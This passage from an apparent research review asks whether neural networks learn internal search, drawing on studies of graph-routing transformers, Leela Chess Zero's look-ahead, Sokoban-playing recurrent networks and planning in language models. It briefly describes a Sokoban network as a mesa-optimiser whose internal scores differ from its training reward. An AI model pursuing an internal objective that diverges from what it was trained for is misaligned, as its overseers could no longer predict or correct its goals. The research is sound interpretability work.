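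In a comment, Vendrov said that Wentworth's post had made inner search seem substantially more likely, and that the existence of general methods for producing rules of thumb was a strong argument for it. But Vendrov thought the point about smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly. *Searching for Search* (2022) explains that a transformer layer can't pass information back to itself, so if a search uses the same subroutine at several stages, training has to learn it separately in several layers.

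This restriction applies to sequential steps. Within a layer, a transformer applies the same weights at every position in its input, so it could learn a check once and run it on many candidates at the same time, if it has enough positions to hold them. Transformers should therefore be better suited to a search that compares many candidates in a few rounds than to one that follows a few candidates through many rounds.

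The two sides also defined search differently. For Wentworth, a general-purpose search is any process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Vendrov counts only processes that evaluate several candidates and return the best, which is close to the meaning in claim 3. A network could meet Wentworth's definition without comparing candidates, so evidence for search in his sense is not necessarily evidence for claim 3.

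### Short programs and small weights

Vendrov still rejected the argument from compression. Wentworth had defended it by saying that a method that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the weights carry out the method and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov replied that training favours small weights, which need not mean short programs, but he accepted that it would matter a great deal if someone proved that favouring small weights is roughly equivalent to favouring short programs.

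The title of *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) equates the smallest possible overall size of a network's weights with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. But this doesn't show that training finds the smallest weights. Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for running time, so the shortest program may need far more steps than a fixed-depth network has.

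Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe more limited evidence for a preference for simplicity. In wide networks, a disproportionately large share of possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. They also cite a result showing that, under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of a network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that does the same job. They leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

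A program that checks 16,384 sets in a loop is short because it contains the instructions for a check only once. A circuit has no loops, so it needs a separate copy of the check for each set. A preference for small circuits would therefore count against search, even though a preference for short programs would favour it.

The amount of training data matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a model's description and how well the model compresses the data. With fourteen weights, 1,024 checks save 0.96 bits per question, so a search that takes a million extra bits to describe would save more bits than it adds after slightly more than a million questions. With enough data, a long list of special rules would also save more bits than it adds, so the shortness of a search is less of an advantage for networks with very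 large training sets.

### Trying out hidden cells

The problem of the weights resembles a rule 30 experiment in which Finzi and colleagues hid up to five starting cells from the network. The network reached the ideal hedge, but the training it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, h. It predicts the new cells one at a time, and each correct value gives it more information about the hidden ones.

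A network would get this result if it ran all 2^h possible starting rows through the rule and discarded those that conflicted with the new cells it had already seen. Finzi and colleagues say their results are consistent with this strategy, but they did not look inside the network to check.

Other explanations are possible. The networks all had three layers and the same width, so computation grew exponentially in training but not in the forward pass. There were at most 32 possible starting rows, few enough for a network to learn each case separately without a general procedure for testing them. According to an appendix, the computing power was also well below what a brute-force search through the hidden bits would need, which is hard to reconcile with the suggested strategy.

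Rule 30 even allows some direct deduction. Each new cell takes the old value of its left neighbour, reversed if either the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. The left neighbour's old value can therefore be worked out from the new value and the other two old values, without trying both possibilities. So the experiment only weakly supports the idea that the network finds its hedge by search.

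Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers to run rule 30 backwards, predicting the starting row from the row eight steps later. The transformers' loss stayed above the minimum, so any search they were doing was not good enough to solve the problem. Checking a proposed starting row should be easy, since transformers learned to predict forwards as well as is theoretically possible. But for a row of n cells, blind search would have to consider up to 2^n starting rows, so a small search would gain very little.

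### Simulation is not search

The rule 54 experiment compares special-case rules with simulation, which is different from search. A simulation applies a known rule to each state to get the next, while a search considers alternatives and selects among them. Predicting a row of cells 64 steps ahead requires enough steps but no choice between alternatives.

In that experiment, the "looped" model, which writes out every fourth row, outperformed direct prediction once computing power passed a threshold. At that point the amount of structure in the best model dropped abruptly, presumably because the rule has a much shorter description than a catalogue of patterns and their collisions.

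The result supports Vendrov below the threshold, where the network had too little computation to run a general procedure and a growing collection of special rules did better. Once the network had enough computation, a short general procedure replaced the special rules, which supports the compression argument.

But unlike a network that answers in one pass, the looped model was trained on the correct intermediate rows and could use additional forward passes to write them out. The comparison also counted description length, which favoured short procedures in a way that ordinary training may not.

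Simulation can still be part of a search, because a network that compares chess moves by their consequences has to work out where each move leads. If it has too few layers to follow one line of play to the end, it can't compare several lines by how they end either, so it has to evaluate intermediate positions using rules it learned in training.

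## What internal search has been found in trained networks, and what caused it?

Playing strength alone can't show whether a network searches or relies on very good rules, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

### What counts as evidence

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. A similar standard works for claim 3. The network must represent candidate answers or moves for the given instance, some part of it must score them, and changing those representations must change the output.

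A network may not use the information a probe finds in it, so researchers also overwrite some of its activations during a forward pass to see whether the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies both tests to rhyming couplets. If a probe can read the coming rhyme from one place in a language model, that place contains information about the rhyme. It counts as causally active only if replacing its activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme makes the model write that other rhyme.

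Several processes can meet part of this standard. A network may expand every possibility in parallel, as pointer doubling does. It may follow a single line of play, working out its own move, the opponent's reply and its next move. Or it may follow several lines and choose among them based on where they lead, as claim 3 describes.

### Merging paths in a graph

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained small transformers to find routes through maps of one-way connections. The network reads the connections, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a route to the goal. It answers in one pass, and training uses log loss.

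A map's difficulty depends on its lookahead, the number of steps the network has to follow before the right branch reaches the goal or all the wrong branches end, whichever comes first. In randomly generated maps the lookahead is usually one or two. A six-layer network trained on such maps did badly on longer lookaheads, even five, which had appeared in its training data. The same network was almost perfect after training on maps in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and easy clues were no help.

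The successful networks used a method that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. For each node, the network keeps a set of other nodes that can be reached from it. Suppose the set for node 1 contains node 3, and the set for node 3 contains node 5. Attention copies node 3's set into node 1's, which then also contains node 5. This happens for all the nodes at once, as in pointer doubling, so the sets can double in size with each layer.

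To identify this method, the researchers changed the attention weights in the last layer one at a time and marked those whose change lowered the network's score for its chosen answer. They worked back through the earlier layers similarly. Then they replaced node labels and erased positions in the input to see what each important step depended on. A map counted as explained if an unbroken chain of merging steps covered every node on the route. Across 2,000 maps, path merging explained almost all the trained networks' answers, and the analysis did not find it in an untrained network. The trained networks may also have used other methods.

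Many merges combined smaller sets than they could have. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also solved lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none longer. It had more layers than its training maps required, so training did not reward it for making full use of doubling.

The causal evidence here is good, but the process is mostly exhaustive expansion. The network computes what each node can reach, including nodes irrelevant to the question. At the end it has to pick a neighbour that leads to the goal, so it does choose between candidates, using a very simple test for each.

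Path merging became harder to learn as the maps grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each map size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero on the largest maps. They also trained networks of different sizes on maps with up to 31 nodes. The larger networks reached a loss of about 1 nat sooner, but they were no quicker to get from there to the full solution. Spreading probability evenly over three answers gives roughly that loss, so these networks may have been hedging. If so, they had a lot to gain from search, and extra size did not help them find it. Letting networks write out a search step by step did not solve the problem on larger maps either.

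*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained models on questions of a single planning depth, with feedback only on whether they had reached the right final goal. The models discovered deeper plans than earlier research had suggested, but they fell well short of small transformers trained with a curriculum, which plan at least 15 steps almost perfectly in one forward pass.

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) compared several versions of a four-layer transformer trained on the same data. Each question gives a start and two possible destinations, and the network has to identify which destination can be reached from the start. The training routes had three to six links. One version answered in a single pass. Another fed its final internal state back in as a new input until it had produced six such states, so it ran 24 layers in sequence with the same four sets of weights.

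In the training maps, the correct destination tended to have fewer incoming links. The one-pass version relied heavily on this shortcut, and its accuracy depended strongly on whether a test map had the same pattern. The repeated version was much less sensitive to the pattern and did better on routes of seven to twelve links. Its internal states tracked a set of reachable nodes that spread outward from the start.

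Cheng and Zhang tested whether the network used these states. They swapped two links halfway along an eight-link route, which made the other destination correct, and copied a state from the altered run into the original run. At the most effective step, this raised the share of answers that switched to the other destination by about 70 percentage points. The network again searches by expansion, this time from a single starting point, and then matches the result against two candidates.

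### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose tree search uses a neural network. The network plays strongly even without the search, with a Lichess rating of over 2600 from one forward pass per position. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested Leela's network for look-ahead in positions that were likely to need it. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the about 22,500 that the network solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. This selection happens to suit claim 3, because these puzzles lie between the boundaries of the two networks. The study doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

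The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. They found three signs that the network takes the third move into account when it chooses the first.

The researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced its internal numbers for a single square with those from the altered board. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move enough, on average, to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square would have lowered it only to 37%.

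They also found a component of the attention mechanism that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one link would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Cutting the component's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

Finally, a probe predicted the third move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy. Together these results show that the network represents a future move and that its present choice depends on that representation. But all the tests follow the winning line, so they show look-ahead along one line, not whether the network compares it with others. The opponent's reply was also not as important. In 83% of the puzzles it lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, so the network may have had little to work out.

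*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe's accuracy fell with distance and was low at the seventh move, though still better than on a network with random weights. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The same attention component was important for the later moves, but mainly when the moves followed certain patterns, such as a piece capturing on the square where another had just landed. It was especially important when the line ended in checkmate.

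Cruz also examined 609 positions with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is the best evidence that Leela compares alternatives, but the effect could also arise without such comparison. If separate patterns support the two moves, damaging one pattern lowers its move's score and so raises the other move's probability. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

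### Solutions that the network discards

Even if Leela looks ahead, its answer may not follow from what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They switched off everything the later layers add, keeping only their rescaling, and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities.

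In a tournament between these cut-off versions, the network's rating rose from 351 with no layers to 993 after six, 1082 after eleven, 1670 after fourteen and 2268 after all fifteen, so most of its strength becomes usable only in the last few layers. The probabilities it gave to moves were about equally spread out at every depth, so the later layers mainly changed which moves ranked highest instead of gradually sharpening an early guess.

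Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzles" for those where the network ranked the right move first at an intermediate layer but a wrong one first at the end. Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Some would arise by chance, since each extra layer is another opportunity to pick the right move. But the forgotten puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles in the same study.

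The evidence that look-ahead produced the intermediate solutions is less complete. In some forgotten puzzles, the network showed look-ahead and still ranked the correct move first just before the final layer. Cutting the link between the third and first moves removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, something else must also have supported the correct move.

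The network's final choice was usually cautious. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move. To test whether a learned preference for safety was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues altered the internal numbers late in the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

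Leela's network also estimates the chances of winning from any position. When it was run on the positions after the correct move and after its own choice, it rated the correct move higher in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. An outside program that compared just these two positions would nearly always have chosen the better move. Whatever comparison takes place within one pass is therefore less reliable than a very small explicit search. These puzzles are also an exception to claim 1, because the network is often able to find the solution but still gives a different answer.

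### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest case of internal search comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examined a type of network called DRC, which runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next. It learns by reinforcement learning and has no built-in model of the game.

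Bush and colleagues trained probes to read the network's prediction of whether it would push a box off each square, and in which direction. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first formed a direct but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves, its plans improved during the extra computation.

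They then changed the network's plans by adding numbers to its internal state. In levels with a short and a long route, these numbers marked the short route as unused and pointed to the start of the long one. At the third layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Adding random numbers of a similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

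*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. Training rewards the network for sometimes walking in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. A network with a fixed number of layers per move can therefore do more sequential computation by wasting moves, much as a language model does by writing tokens.

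*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later clarified how the network scores its plans. It found that certain parts of the internal state each stand for a direction, and that a high value at a square means a box or the player will move in that direction from there. The weights extend each route by a square or so at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it, leaving room for an alternative.

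If two routes remain, the one with the higher values suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they removed the weights through which the routes inhibit each other, both stayed active. This mechanism includes candidate routes, an evaluation of them and an effect on behaviour. Similar mechanisms appeared in four other networks trained from different starting points.

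The authors conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. They note that its internal scores differ slightly from the training reward. Training penalised each step slightly, but the scores don't depend on a route's length. The network favours short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. It runs through nine layers before each move and carries its plans over to the next move, so the search continues from one pass to the next.

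### How far ahead language models plan

Language models seem to plan over much shorter distances. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal numbers at each point in its chain of thought. In one of their 12 tasks, the model has to say whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list, and it counts through the list in writing. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of 51% after the second-last digit, no better than a guess, and 97% after the last. This model had trained on the task with reinforcement learning, but Qwen3-32B gave similar results without that training.

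In another task, where the model has to decide whether two points lie on the same loop, the probe could read the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or loop. On general knowledge questions, the probe found a hint of the answer at the start of the chain. But this hint was less accurate than the model's own answers without the chain, so Xu and colleagues describe it as a rough impression rather than the result of a plan.

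A probe can miss information that a model uses. A model that writes out its steps also gains little from working them out in advance, so these results may underestimate what a model could learn to do in a single pass.

Rhyming couplets offer more evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) looks for a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, and for words in the second line that lead up to the rhyme. It reports evidence of such planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that altering the representation of the rhyme changed the rhyme written by the larger Qwen3 models it tested, but it found no strong sign that these models chose earlier words to prepare for the rhyme. In both cases, the model has a target for the end of the line, but it could have chosen that target without comparing several.

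Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed models' internal states into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared with different continuations. They found that the states contained information about correct continuations that the model did not go on to write. This is weak evidence of search, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct continuations has to represent all of them even if it does not search.

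### Rival explanations

According to claim 3, networks learn to search because log loss rewards them for solving questions just beyond those they can already solve. The search found in each of these systems has other possible explanations.

| Network | What researchers found | What training rewarded | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph transformers | Expansion of all reachable sets | Predicting the next node, with log loss | A specially balanced mix of maps |
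| Leela's network | Look-ahead along one line, perhaps two | Matching the results of a tree search | The search behind the targets |
| Repeated four-layer transformer | Expansion from the start | Giving the correct final answer | Repeated layers, more sequential steps |
| Sokoban networks | Extending, pruning and choosing routes | Solving levels | Reinforcement learning, repeated layers, a design that matches the grid |
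| Language models | Mostly short-range planning | Predicting text, with later training in some cases | Plans in the human text they learned from |

Leela's look-ahead is the hardest to interpret. The engine generates its training data by playing against itself. In each position, a tree search guided by the network tries out moves, and the network then learns to match the share of visits that each move received. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a similar process in AlphaGo Zero, in which the network absorbs the search results into its weights, which strengthens the next round of search. Leela's look-ahead may therefore imitate a search that programmers wrote.

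However, the targets contain only the search's conclusions, not the lines it examined, so the network still has to find its own way of reaching them. Training here also uses log loss. Because the search starts from the network's preferences and usually improves on them, many targets are probably a little better than the network can manage yet. Such training may supply the questions that claim 3 requires. Alternatively, the targets may help because they rate many moves at once, which gives the network more information than a single correct answer would. These explanations are hard to separate in chess because most sources of good moves, including Stockfish and strong human players, also use search.

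The forgotten puzzles show that a good training target isn't enough. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on them, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution. But the positions most likely never came up in training, and the network instead favoured safe moves, which work well in more typical games.

Graph transformers with the same design and the same loss handled long lookaheads after training on the balanced maps, but failed after training on ordinary random ones. The two kinds of maps differed in how common long lookaheads were. All of these lookaheads were within the network's capacity, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of questions just beyond it.

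Cheng and Zhang's one-pass network may have been trained on questions too hard for its depth. The training routes had up to six links, while Ma and Sojoudi's construction looks only three steps ahead with four layers. The construction gives only a lower bound on what four layers can do, but if three steps is close to the real limit, many of the questions were out of reach and the network learned a shortcut instead, much as the networks of Ye and colleagues did.

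The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reusing weights from the effect of adding sequential steps, because the repeated network reused its weights and had six times as many steps. A third version, with six blank tokens but no extra sequential steps, relied on the same shortcut as the one-pass version, so extra parallel computation alone was not enough to prevent the shortcut. A 24-layer network with separate weights in every layer would show whether the reuse matters.

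Repeating layers doesn't seem to be essential for search in Sokoban, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no repeated layers. These agents learned to search because it helped them solve levels, in a game where following a usually reliable rule can make a level unsolvable with one push. They were not trained on correct answers with log loss, so search can develop without the gain from replacing a hedge with a sharp answer. Bush and colleagues leave open how much the network's design and the game each contributed.

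Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce long plans. Xu and colleagues trained a model with it, but the model still worked out its answers one step at a time, presumably because it could write the steps down. The choice of prediction task also seems to matter little in language models. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that training a model to predict several tokens at once, instead of just the next one, made it only modestly less short-sighted.

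No published study seems to have varied the share of questions that are slightly too hard for a network and measured how this affects the amount of internal search it learns. Ye and colleagues came close by varying the share of graphs too large for their networks, but the method they measured expands all routes at once without comparing candidates. Finzi and colleagues varied the number of hidden cells but did not look inside the network.

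The graph task of Saparov and colleagues would suit the missing experiment. One could train copies of the same network on maps whose lookahead is within its capacity, then split the copies into three groups. The first group would also train on maps that are one or two steps too long, the second on maps that are far too long, and the third on more maps within capacity, to control for the amount of training. If claim 3 is right, the first group should show the most internal search. Adding maps with several promising branches would let the test detect comparison of alternatives as well as path merging.
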